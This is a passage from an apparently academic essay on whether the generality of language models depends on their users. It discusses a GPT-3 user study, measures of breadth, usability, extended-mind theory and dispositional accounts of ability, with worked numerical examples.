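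To measure these terms, Moreno Casares and colleagues asked 36 volunteers to write prompts for a model on four tasks, with three problems each. The tasks were to work out a discounted price, email a customer about an investment, suggest a recipe from a list of ingredients and utensils, and write a song about animals for a two-year-old. The researchers gave the 432 prompts to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and sent each reply to the prompt's writer, who found the answer in it and rated how useful it was. Another 34 volunteers did the same tasks without a model and rated their own work. The researchers timed everyone and converted the ratings to a loss between 0 (most useful) and 1 (least useful).

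| Task | Average loss with GPT-3 | Average loss without it | Faster way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted price | 0.61 | 0.31 | Without GPT-3 |
| Email to a customer | 0.59 | 0.38 | Without GPT-3 |
| Recipe | 0.35 | 0.35 | Without GPT-3 |
| Song | 0.47 | 0.47 | No clear difference |

People were slower with GPT-3 on three of the four tasks, and on two of those they also got worse results. Moreno Casares and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was far from being a general-purpose system in everyday use. Some of the comparisons are rough. In the recipe task, the unaided volunteers just named a dish, while GPT-3 often wrote a whole recipe calling for ingredients that weren't on the list. The volunteers also judged their own work, which people tend to do generously. GPT-3 is now very old, and the researchers expected the results to change as models improved and users adapted to them, so trials with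 newer models are a better guide to how much users matter now. The study's lasting contribution is its method, which measures the user's time as well as the quality of the answer.

In the email task, a third of the prompts didn't contain enough information for the model to do the job, compared with at most 14 per cent in the other tasks. If a prompt leaves out whether the customer made or lost money, even an excellent writer would have to guess. A better system might ask for the missing detail, though, so the user isn't solely responsible for this kind of failure.

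A language model can fail because it lacks the ability or because it misunderstood the request. Moreno Casares and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at how failures vary with difficulty. If a model does well on easy problems and worse on hard ones, it must have understood the request but lacked the ability to solve the harder problems. If it fails even on the easiest problems, it may have misunderstood what the user wanted.

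The discount task gave the clearest result. A member of the research team rated GPT-3's answers, and the average loss was 0.71 on the easiest problem and rose on harder ones. The researchers took the high starting point as a sign of misunderstanding and the rise as a sign of limited ability. The other three tasks showed no clear trend. The discount result is still ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge in describing their method, because a model that can't do simple arithmetic would also fail on the easiest problem. Schellaert and colleagues later suggested checking more directly by asking the model the same question in several ways. If it answers one version correctly, it probably has the ability even if it fails the others.

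If a model responded equally well to every reasonable wording of a task, the choice of prompt would not matter. In the formula, $v_h$ would be the same for every prompt a user might write for a task, and the prompt probabilities would drop out because they add up to 1. Most of the gap between the two bakers would disappear, but the gap between a baker and a florist might remain because they would still bring different tasks and value different things. How much generality depends on users' wording may therefore change as models improve, even if the definition stays the same.

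### Usefulness and breadth

The 2023 definition requires a wide range of tasks, but the formula has no term for how wide that range is. If a choir director uses software only to move songs into a lower key, a program that does this perfectly, with no effort on her part, gets the highest possible $V_h$ for her even if it can't do anything else.

The formula gives an average, so it can hide differences in breadth, as the total score of Hendrycks and colleagues can. The narrower of two systems can even score higher. Suppose a florist has five kinds of task. Replies to customers make up 80 per cent of what she needs, and delivery routes, tax records, posters and stock lists make up 5 per cent each. System P is worth 0.95 to her on replies and nothing on the rest, while System Q is worth 0.7 on everything. The formula gives P 0.76 and Q 0.70. She may well be right to choose P, but it would be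 strange to call it the more general system for her.

One way to measure breadth is to calculate the share of the florist's kinds of task on which a system reaches some threshold of value. With a threshold of 0.6, P covers one of her five and Q covers all five. The measure would still be relative to her, because a tester would average the system's value on each kind of task over the prompts she is likely to write.

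This measure has its own problems. At a threshold of 0.75, P still covers one kind of task and Q covers none, so a tester would have to report results at several thresholds. The result also depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. If complaints, orders and condolences count as three separate kinds of reply, P covers three of seven kinds. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, point out that nobody has a settled way to decide where one task ends and another begins.

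The choir director's program would still score 100 per cent. Reporting "one of one" for her and "five of five" for the florist would help, because the percentage alone doesn't show how little the choir director needs. But someone who thinks generality means covering a user's needs can insist that the program is fully general for her. Most people would find this odd, which suggests that the ordinary idea of generality isn't wholly relative to a user's needs.

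The costs in $v_h$ make the mismatch with breadth worse. Schellaert and colleagues note that a user with more varied tasks has fewer chances to reuse a prompt, and so has a higher cost per task. If two people get equally good answers from the same model, the one who uses it for more kinds of task will tend to have the lower $V_h$. A measure of breadth should not give a system a lower score because its users have broad needs.

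The first factor is supposed to describe what a user needs. The easiest way to estimate it is to look at what he asks for, but this can mislead. A beginner who got useless forecasts, gave up on them and now uses the model only to check the spelling on his signs would appear very well served. Schellaert and colleagues recognise that experience with a system changes which tasks a person thinks it can do. A tester could avoid the problem by asking people about their work instead of relying on their chat histories.

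### Usability under another name?

Designers have long had a similar concept in usability. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfyingly particular users can achieve particular goals with a product in a particular context. It adds that usability in this sense "is not an attribute of a product", because it is an outcome of people using the product.

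Critics can therefore object that human-centred generality is just usability. A camera with forty settings still has all forty if its owner uses only two. Similarly, the bakery model might be no less general for a beginner, only less usable. If so, it would be clearer to use "generality" for the system's range and "usability" for how much of that range people can use.

The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, quoted on the design website Konigi, draws a similar distinction between usability and utility, which is whether a product does what its users need. But he also says that a system that could in theory do what you want is no good if you can't make it do so. The reply to the objection starts from this second point. People operate a language model by giving it commands, so behaviour that none of their commands will produce is useless to them.

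The comparison with a camera also fails because a language model has no fixed list of abilities. A camera's maker can list its settings without knowing who will buy it. Older voice assistants were similar because, as Moreno Casares and colleagues note, they worked from a fixed repertoire of tasks. To find out what a language model can do, a tester has to prompt it and look at the results, so she can't complete an inventory of its abilities before considering how the prompts are worded.

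Still, a model can have an ability that a particular user can't draw on. If the florist can't get a delivery plan out of the model but her nephew gets one on his first attempt, it is natural to say that the model could produce one all along. The reply gives a good reason to measure what particular users can get from a model, but it doesn't prove that this is what generality is.

The objection works better against the formula than against the definition. A product can be highly usable for a single goal, and $V_h$ can be high for a user with a single task, so it is hard to see what $V_h$ measures beyond usability and utility combined. The definition, unlike the formula, also requires a wide range of tasks. A measure that included that range would show how much of a person's work the system can help with, which a usability score for one goal does not.

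### A more radical view

Barack and Jaegle take dependence on circumstances much further. They argue that intelligence is sociocultural (it arises in particular societies), particular (it varies with what each creature or system has adapted to) and incommensurable (no single scale can rank all its forms). On their view, intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, which includes tools, surroundings and other people.

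Barack and Jaegle compare Fred, a master toolmaker of the Stone Age, with George, who pushes buttons in a factory in the year 3000. George's machines produce far better tools than Fred's, with hardly any effort from George. Fred would do badly on a modern aptitude test, but so would George on a test of the skills needed in Fred's world. Even if Fred had grown up in George's world, we couldn't assume that he would excel there, because some of the traits behind his success, such as great manual control, might matter less. Barack and Jaegle conclude that we can't say who is more intelligent until we specify the tasks and the context, and that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible. In their view, a large collection of benchmarks measures only how well a system does on that collection.

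Human-centred generality doesn't require any of this. Its formula lets a tester compare X and Y for the same user, or for many users if she states how she averages over them. Barack and Jaegle also allow comparisons once the tester fixes the tasks and context, but they deny that the results show a general ability.

The forecasts by Zhou and colleagues are a problem for this stronger claim, because they carried over to unfamiliar benchmarks. Barack and Jaegle could answer that those tests all used the same way of prompting, and so covered only a single context in their sense.

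## Whether generality belongs to the person and the system together

Barack and Jaegle treat tools as part of the context in which a person is intelligent. Schellaert and colleagues go further, arguing that language models are best understood as cognitive extenders, tools that literally become part of someone's mind. If they are right, the experienced baker and her model are a single thinking system while she works on her forecast, and the generality may belong to that system rather than to the model.

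### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers proposed in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some thinking happens outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. They cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's finding that a player takes about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape 90 degrees in her imagination, but only about 300 to rotate it on the screen with a button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the button does, we would probably call the implant's work part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently, since the only obvious difference is that it is outside her skull.

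Their general rule, now known as the parity principle, is that if something in the world does a job we would call thinking had it happened in the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. They argue that Otto did too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

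Clark and Chalmers limit what counts as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily find things in it, and automatically accepts what he reads there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, but they are less sure that this is necessary. They expected the Internet to fail several of these conditions for most people. According to a note on the paper, their names appear in order of how strongly they believe its thesis, so Chalmers was less convinced than Clark.

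### From notebooks to AI extenders

Vold and Hernández-Orallo, in *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, imagine a modern Otto called Helen, who is 80, has Alzheimer's disease and wears glasses that label objects, recognise her family's faces and keep her diary. Otto's notebook only stores what he wrote in it, whereas Helen's glasses do some of the recognising for her.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold had already introduced AI extenders in *AI Extenders* (2019). They define a cognitive extender as something outside a person that is coupled to her in a way that helps her think, and whose benefit disappears when she no longer has it. An AI extender is a cognitive extender whose abilities come from AI. The definition excludes drugs, because they work inside the brain, and rules of thumb a person has learned, because she no longer needs anything outside her head to use them.

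Extenders lie on a continuum from systems that do a task without the person to methods she has learned so well that she no longer needs the machine.

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| The machine does the task for her | It translates a whole novel while she does something else |
| They work as a team | Each translates half the chapters, and she compares the results |
| The machine extends her | She works through the text with it, leaving it the easy sentences and correcting its mistakes |
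| She learns from the machine | She picks up a translation method from it and can then use the method alone |

Hernández-Orallo and Vold write $A[E]$ for a person *A* extended by a tool *E*, and $A+E$ for a team of the two. They think *E* must lack autonomy to count as an extension of *A* rather than a collaborator. The extended person may do better than the person or the tool could alone. For example, someone who knows a little of both languages can notice when a machine translation makes no sense.

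The parity principle doesn't cover every such case, because AI can do things no brain can, which leaves nothing in the head to compare it with. Vold and Hernández-Orallo therefore favour a later argument for extended minds, which allows the brain and the tool to do different jobs as long as they are well integrated. They treat integration as a matter of degree that depends on facts about the person, such as how much she relies on the tool, how much she trusts it and how closely it is adapted to her. The same model could therefore be an extender for one baker and an ordinary tool for another.

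### Are prompted models extenders?

The argument from extended minds to generality has four steps:

1. A prompted model is an extender of its user's mind.
2. A person and her extender think as a single system.
3. The range of tasks that this thinking makes possible belongs to whatever does the thinking.
4. Generality therefore belongs to the person and the model together.

Much of this argument draws on Schellaert and colleagues, who say that testers could evaluate a person and an AI system together as a cognitive system in its own right. But they don't conclude that generality belongs to the pair, since their definition still describes how general a system is for a user.

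Prompted models only sometimes meet the conditions for an extender. The experienced baker may have her model open all day, but the beginner uses his twice a month. Trust is a bigger problem, because Otto automatically accepts what he reads in his notebook, while a sensible user checks a forecast before hiring someone based on it. Users who check carefully therefore satisfy Otto's conditions less well than users who believe everything they read.

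Another difficulty is that a model can write a paragraph nobody has ever read, let alone accepted, whereas Otto's notebook contains only what he put there. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past acceptance matters, so their account may still allow for this. Their Tetris example is a better comparison than the notebook, because they meant the conditions about trust for beliefs, and a rotating block isn't a belief. Similarly, the model could be part of the baker's reasoning while she uses it to work on the forecast, even if its contents aren't among her beliefs. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate category for cases such as writing and drawing with generative AI, which suggests that the notebook is not an adequate comparison for them.

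In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark predicts that people will routinely extend their minds with "more personalized A.I.", provided the information is properly integrated with what their brains know.

Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, argue that the 2019 account is too narrow because it assumes that an AI system can extend someone's mind only if the system isn't autonomous, and that extension always improves the person's abilities. They distinguish constitutive, complementary and substitutive relations between a person and an AI system. Roughly, the baker might depend on the model to reason, share the reasoning with it, or leave the reasoning to it. They also stress that extension is dynamic, so one kind of relation can change into another.

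Counting only helpful tools as extenders would give a tester too favourable a picture of generality, because it would leave out pairs that can do less than the person could alone. In the GPT-3 trial by Moreno Casares and colleagues, people took longer over emails with the model and got worse results. Someone who came to rely on a tool like that might be able to do less with it than without it.

Even with a broader definition, a person who hardly uses the model isn't coupled to it. If generality belonged only to coupled pairs, no one could say how general the model is for the beginner, whose trouble with it raised the question.

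### Does the pencil think?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke against Clark, in which he explains that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They argue that coupling is different from constitution, so a pencil can affect a mathematician's thinking without being part of it. They have made the same point with the kidneys. The heart and blood vessels bring blood to the kidneys and so affect the filtering, but the filtering happens only in the kidneys.

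*Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* argues that supporters of extended minds neglect the question of what makes a process cognitive. Without an answer, it is hard to say whether a notebook takes part in thinking or merely helps with it. The paper claims only that human minds don't extend beyond the head, not that no mind could.

Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that these objections don't undermine his argument. The joke is a little unfair, because defenders of the extended mind don't need to claim that the pencil thinks. A single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but it can be part of a brain that does. Clark and Chalmers also base their argument about Otto on what his notebook does, not only on its coupling to him. Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) likewise defends the extended mind against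 both of Adams and Aizawa's objections.

But Kirchhoff argues in *Extended cognition and constitution* that parity arguments, which appeal to the notebook's job, either count too much as part of the mind or leave unsettled how precisely to describe that job. Neither a broad nor a detailed description is obviously right. If the job is just "storing information that someone can look up", a public library might count as part of the mind of anyone with a library card. If we describe human memory in detail, including how a smell can remind someone of a whole afternoon, Otto's notebook no longer does the same job.

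In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for extended minds confuses coupling with constitution, but they think Fred Adams and Aizawa have raised a good question about when thinking spreads across a coupled system. They answer that it does so only when the whole system takes responsibility for what its activity means. It isn't clear that the baker and her model pass this test. Only she has to defend the forecast to her bank, so the responsibility seems to be hers alone.

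A language model is also much less like a pencil than Otto's notebook is, because, as Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out, AI extenders do some cognitive processing themselves. This makes the pencil joke less damaging, but it also weakens the case for treating the person and the model as one mind. If the model can do cognitive work, the pair might be two systems working together, like a baker and her accountant. Hernández-Orallo and Vold rule this out on the grounds that the model lacks autonomy, which is one of the assumptions Cassinadri and Bianchini reject.

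The philosopher Robert Rupert prefers a less radical account, embedded cognition, in which people depend heavily on tools when they think, but the thinking stays in the head. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, the two accounts differ on whether parts of the environment are ever literally parts of a mind. An embedded account of Otto might be that he believes the address is in his notebook, looks it up, and only then believes that the museum is on 53rd Street.

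Clark and Chalmers object that this makes Otto's behaviour needlessly complicated to explain, because we would have to mention the notebook when explaining almost everything he does. The objection is fair for Otto, who depends on his notebook constantly, but much weaker for the beginner, whose two conversations a month are easy to mention separately.

We can decide whether results depend on the user without settling this dispute. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app. She has become very good at getting around the city, but her navigation skills would be negligible without the app. The paper notes that a person's agency depends on such tools whether they are part of her cognition or only influence it. Likewise, a model's results depend on its user whether or not the model is part of the user's cognition.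 An experienced woodturner can make bowls on a lathe where a novice would ruin the wood, and we can explain the difference without treating the lathe as part of anyone's mind. Human-centred generality can therefore be relative to users even if Adams and Aizawa are right.

### What belongs to the pair, and what to its parts

The extended mind thesis doesn't show that generality is relative to users, either. Otto's notebook may be part of his mind, but it still has a fixed number of pages. Similarly, a model could be part of a baker's mind and still have a range of its own, which it would keep if she gave it to someone else.

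Some properties belong only to a whole. A choir can sing in harmony, for example, but no singer can do so alone. Generality could likewise belong only to the person and the system together, but supporters of this view need an argument for it, and the claim that minds extend into tools doesn't provide one. Models can also answer thousands of varied test questions with no user present, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' study. Someone wrote those questions, but it is hard to see why that would make the range of questions a model can answer belong entirely to a person and system together.

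Clark and Chalmers accept that the brain, perhaps with the rest of the body, is a portable package of abilities that is "of interest in its own right". A model is at least as portable, since a company can copy it to a new user in minutes. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Wilson and Clark's description of extended cognition, in which the inner and outer contributions are deeply integrated but usually very different in nature. If they are different, it makes sense to study them separately as well as together.

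Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has written 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. On their view, the two men have different beliefs because their notebooks differ. Beliefs are then relational properties of the body but may be intrinsic to the body and notebook together. Generality could work in the same way. If we copied the experienced baker as well as her model, both pairs would have the same range. By the duplicate test, the pair view can therefore treat generality as intrinsic to the pair rather than relational, even though it depends on the relation between the user and her model.

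It also matters whose mind has been extended. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that human cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". On that view, the baker is at the centre of the pair, and the pair's range is how much she can do with the model's help. This doesn't answer the question of how general the model is. The same paper suggests that a machine could sometimes be at the centre, with people extending it. A translation program that sends difficult sentences to human translators might be an example, and its extended range would include some of their abilities.

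*GPT is all you need* proposes "Hybrid AGI", a general intelligence made up of people and AI systems in continuous partnership, which is closer to a team than to an extended person. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* draws the same distinction between two research traditions. Extended-mind theory is about when a tool belongs to an individual's cognitive system, while research on distributed cognition is about how people and tools coordinate their work. Someone could therefore measure the range of tasks that a bakery's staff and its AI system can do together without deciding whether the system is part of anyone's mind.

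The range of tasks a person and a model can do together can be a misleading measure of the model. Imagine that an accountant can do five kinds of financial task unaided and a beginner can do one. With the same model, the accountant can still do five and the beginner can do four. The accountant and the model have the wider combined range, but the model has added three kinds of task to the beginner's range and none to the accountant's.

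In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age* (2025), Hernández-Orallo proposes judging each person or machine by its contribution to the human-machine teams it is likely to work in. Although he argues from an extended-mind perspective, his proposal still assesses each team member separately. Each assessment depends on the other members, as the accountant and the beginner illustrate. A model's contribution would therefore be relative to its users, but it would still be a fact about the model's part in the team rather than about the team as a whole.

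### People and models change each other

The pairing of a person and an AI system soon changes. Schellaert and colleagues describe a loop in which people adapt to models while developers adapt the models to people. Early users found that asking a model to show its work improved its arithmetic, and that adding "Yo be real" to a prompt could get it to indicate when it had no answer. People wrote guides to prompting, and a marketplace for prompts appeared. Some users switched from their native language to one that the models handled better.

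Developers collected people's feedback and preferences and used them to train the models further. A slower loop runs through the web. People publish what models write or draw, developers collect some of it as training data, and later models learn from it. Biases in the original data can therefore reappear in later models, and people may come to share them.

This is a problem for anyone who wants a lasting score for a named group of users. In the earlier example, System X was worth 0.9 with a careful prompt and 0.3 with a plain one, while System Y was worth 0.7 and 0.6. A tester might measure both systems for British nurses, who write careful prompts 40 per cent of the time. A year later, after sharing tips, the nurses might write them 70 per cent of the time. If the developer of X then trained it on their conversations and raised the value of a plain prompt to 0.7, careful wording would make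 less difference, and the nurses would use it less often.

| Time | Careful prompts | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 40% | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| After the nurses share tips | 70% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| After the new training | 70% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| After the nurses relax | 20% | 0.74 | 0.62 |

X overtakes Y before anyone has changed either system. X's score later falls from 0.84 to 0.74, again without any change to X. "British nurses" describes the group accurately throughout, so naming the population, as Schellaert and colleagues recommend, isn't enough. Reports of the score also need to include a date and a model version.

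A score from a fixed set of prompts would avoid part of this problem, because it would change only if the system did. But what nurses type could gradually become less like those prompts, making the score a poorer guide to what they get from the system.

Schellaert and colleagues don't measure how quickly any of this happens, and Anthropic's comparison of long-time and newer users gives only a rough idea of how much people learn. The loop might be slow enough for a yearly test to be useful, or a new model might make the test obsolete within a month.

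Personalisation makes it harder to apply one person's score to anyone else. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expected future AI extenders to learn about their user and adapt to her. The better a model suits one nurse, the stronger the case for calling it part of her mind, but the less her results help us predict how well it would serve another nurse.

People can also lose skills that they leave to a machine. According to an article in New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend their minds with generative AI become vulnerable if the service is ever unavailable. Hernández-Orallo and Vold allow for such losses in their definition, since removing an extender may reduce a person's abilities by more than it originally added. For example, a baker might manage three of her five kinds of paperwork before she gets a model, all five with it, and only two when it stops working a year later. The model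 has added two kinds of paperwork compared with what she could do before, but three compared with what she can do without it now, because she has forgotten how to do one of them herself. A tester who makes only the second comparison will give the model a higher score because the baker lost a skill.

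## Whether generality is a fixed disposition that different users bring out differently

If generality is a disposition, like a glass's fragility, a model has a fixed range of tasks it would do under suitable conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On this view, the delivery plan that the florist's nephew got at once was already within the model's range while she was still struggling to get it.

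This fits how people already talk, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability", "capability" and "capacity" among the words for dispositions. The difficulty is deciding which conditions count as "suitable conditions". A paving stone would break under a big enough hammer, but nobody calls it fragile. Similarly, nobody would say that a model can forecast if it could only copy a forecast the user had typed in.

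### What a model can do

A simple rule would be that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the settings that control how random the replies are. Reliability matters because a program that printed random words would very occasionally produce a correct tax return. A single failure is also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test questions, since a model can fail one question because the wording is ambiguous or the model's answer is misread.

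The simple rule still counts a model that copies a forecast as able to forecast. If a tester writes the right answer into every prompt and tells the model to repeat it, the model will be reliably correct. A traditional philosophical analysis of human ability suggests a repair. It holds that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Adaptations of this analysis to machine learning use "trying" in a very thin sense that doesn't require intentions. A model is trying to do a task if that is the best explanation of its output. On this conditional account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, its attempts at the task reliably succeed.

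A tester can check whether a model is attempting a task by changing the prompt. Suppose the prompt tells the model to answer "Lima" whatever comes next, and then asks for the capital of Peru. If the tester changes Peru to Kenya and the answer is still "Lima", the model was following the instruction rather than answering a geography question. If it were attempting the question, its answer would change with the country but stay the same when the tester reworded the question. The check works less well for tasks such as translation, where almost any change of wording changes the task.

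On the conditional account, an output counts as a failure at a task only if it was an attempt at that task. The beginner in the bakery got a page of advice that would fit any shop. That page wasn't an attempt at a month-by-month forecast, so it isn't evidence that the model can't make one. If the experienced owner's prompts reliably produce good forecasts, the model can forecast, even when the beginner is using it.

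The account has trouble with abilities that never show. Training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it attempt those tasks less often without making it worse at them. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could produce an attempt, most people would say it had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that an attempt would succeed. Defenders can add that an attempt must be practically possible, but they then have to say for whom, since an expert might find the right prompt in an afternoon and the florist might never find it.

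The result of a test also depends on how much of the setting the tester holds fixed. If a furniture shop's website lets customers use a language model only through three buttons, the model can still write sonnets, but not for those customers. Similarly, a glass packed in thick foam is still fragile, but the foam masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking when dropped. The parcel as a whole isn't fragile, and the website as a whole can't write sonnets. The answer therefore depends on whether "the system" means the model or the product.

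### Knowing and showing

Psychologists who study babies have to separate what a baby knows from what keeps her from showing it. Babies look longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. They still drop their favourite toys, apparently because they can't control their hands very well. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this case to distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does in a test.

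The distinction would be useless if it excused every failure. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Removing the obstacle hadn't helped much, so Firestone thinks it is safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

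Firestone applies the same method to programs that label pictures. Some of these programs confidently labelled an image of meaningless stripes as a crossword puzzle. The programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to pick from a few of the same labels agreed with them more often than chance would predict. By contrast, nine programs did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone found no obstacle that would explain their poor performance. These programs are old now, but researchers can still test a system by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the system does better.

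A fair test may therefore have to differ from one system to the next. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but below a certain size they suddenly can't. Programs seemed to get worse gradually as the patches shrank, but when researchers chose patches to suit the programs, they found the same sudden drop. By analogy, a fair comparison of two language models might give each one the prompts that suit it best. But the florist writes to both models in the same way, so that comparison could be a poor guide to what she will get.

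Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define a language model's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under ideal conditions". They think researchers often overlook obstacles that are peculiar to models. A tester can ask a model to reply with 1 or 2 to show which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or she can check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. In experiments that Millière and Rathkopf describe, Hu and Frank often got better results by comparing the probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap for puzzles like the one about Sally's marble, where a model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right ending a higher probability.

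Too little computation can also hide what a system is able to do. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The same model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal computation and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds. This gives some reason to think that Zhou and colleagues underestimated o1 by running it on low effort.

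Millière and Rathkopf call an obstacle unfair when it makes the results worse and is conceptually separate from the ability the tester wants to measure. Saying which sentence is better English is separate from tracking grammar, so requiring it is an unfair obstacle in a test of grammar.

This standard doesn't settle every case, such as a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. The models did well on puzzles like "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (the answer is MNQ), but worse when Lewis and Mitchell reordered the alphabet. They concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting along the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a programming language. Counting seems separate from analogy, but someone could reasonably answer that a reasoner who can't apply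 an analogy in an unfamiliar alphabet hasn't fully understood it.

The beginner's vague prompt is also an unfair obstacle if the tester wants to measure forecasting, because working out what someone wants is a different skill. But generality covers every kind of task, including working out what people want when they are unclear, which shop assistants and doctors do all day. A model that makes excellent forecasts but can't tell when it needs to ask for last year's accounts lacks a skill that counts towards generality.

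The size of that gap depends on which view of generality we take. If generality is a disposition, the gap is one kind of task, interpreting vague requests. If generality is relative to users, the gap includes every task for which the beginner's prompts are too vague, which could be most of what he needs.

### The glass and the key

Fragility is a convenient comparison for people who think generality belongs to the system, because a glass's fragility seems to depend only on the glass. But other dispositions seem to depend on an object's surroundings. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argues for this in "A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions" (2003), using, for example, a key's power to open a door. If the owner changes the lock, her old key loses that power, although the key itself is unchanged.

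In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) replies that all dispositions are intrinsic, a view he also attributes to Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis. One of his reasons is that an object seems to have dispositions even in a world that contains nothing else. A key alone in the universe couldn't open a particular front door, because there would be no such door. But it would still turn a lock of a certain shape if there were one, and the same is true of a key whose owner has changed her lock.

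A hotel's master key has something like generality, because it opens every room. An identical copy may open nothing in another hotel, so by the duplicate test, being a master key is relational, while having a shape that fits a certain set of locks is intrinsic. A set of lock picks would open many kinds of lock in many hotels. The less a model depends on particular wording, the more it resembles the lock picks, and the less its generality depends on who uses it.

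A model can also lose an ability without any change in its users. Suppose a model has learned this year's tax rates and can't look up new ones. When the government changes the rates, the model no longer fills in tax forms correctly, even though people ask in the same way and it gives the same answers. Its weights determine what it would write, but whether that is correct also depends on the law. A description of the model alone has to record its answers or specify the circumstances, as in "correct under the 2026 rates".

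In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis follows C. B. Martin in describing how dispositions can come in pairs, so that two things jointly produce a response when they meet. In the bakery example, the model is disposed to write a forecast when it gets accounts and a clear request, and the experienced owner is disposed to supply them. They produce the forecast together, but each had its own disposition before they met. This account keeps what is plausible in the view that generality belongs to the pair, without requiring the two to form a single mind.

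Lewis's paper also explains that a successful test can mislead, because an object might gain a disposition at the moment someone tests for it. For instance, an AI product might download a Welsh dictionary as soon as a user asks for Welsh. Such a product would translate if someone asked, although the model alone couldn't. Similarly, testers who train a model a little further to find out what it can do may give it the ability they are looking for.

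### If users improved overnight

Suppose everyone in a town uses the same model for five kinds of task. On Monday, 30 per cent of their prompts are detailed and the rest are vague. That night they all read a good guide to prompting, and on Tuesday 70 per cent of their prompts are detailed. The model's weights stay the same. The table gives the model's chance of success on each kind of task.

| Task | Vague prompt | Detailed prompt | Monday's average | Tuesday's average |
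|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking spelling | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Writing to customers | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Planning shifts | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Forecasting | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Costing a recipe | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

To count how many kinds of task the model can do, we need to set a minimum chance of success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, similarly sets a minimum probability for counting a problem as reliably solvable by a model. With a minimum of 0.6, the model can do two kinds of task on Monday and four on Tuesday.

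The range of tasks that the model does for its actual users has doubled, and a copy in a town without the guide hasn't matched that increase. In one sense the model hasn't become more general, because its chances with vague and detailed prompts are the same on both days, and the copy has the same chances. But the wider range is a real change, just as it is a real change when a key stops opening a door because the lock has been replaced.

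The model can't reliably cost recipes on either day, because it would succeed only half the time even if every prompt were detailed. The guide helps people bring out what the model would already do. If the developer instead trained the model overnight to ask for missing details, the model itself would change, and it would succeed more often with vague prompts.

### One list, many scores

A much larger table could list every possible combination of task, prompt and user, with the system's chance of success for each in stated circumstances, such as the tax law in force. If the system remembers earlier conversations, the prompt would have to include all of them. Two identical copies of a system would have the same entries, wherever they are and whoever is using them. A system has these chances of success even if nobody ever uses it, just as an unused key has a definite set of locks it would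 turn.

A single score needs something more. For simplicity, take one user, and let $r_M(t,p)$ be the chance that model *M* succeeds for her at task *t* with prompt *p*. An average score is then

$$S_w(M) = \sum_{t,p} w(t,p)\; r_M(t,p)$$

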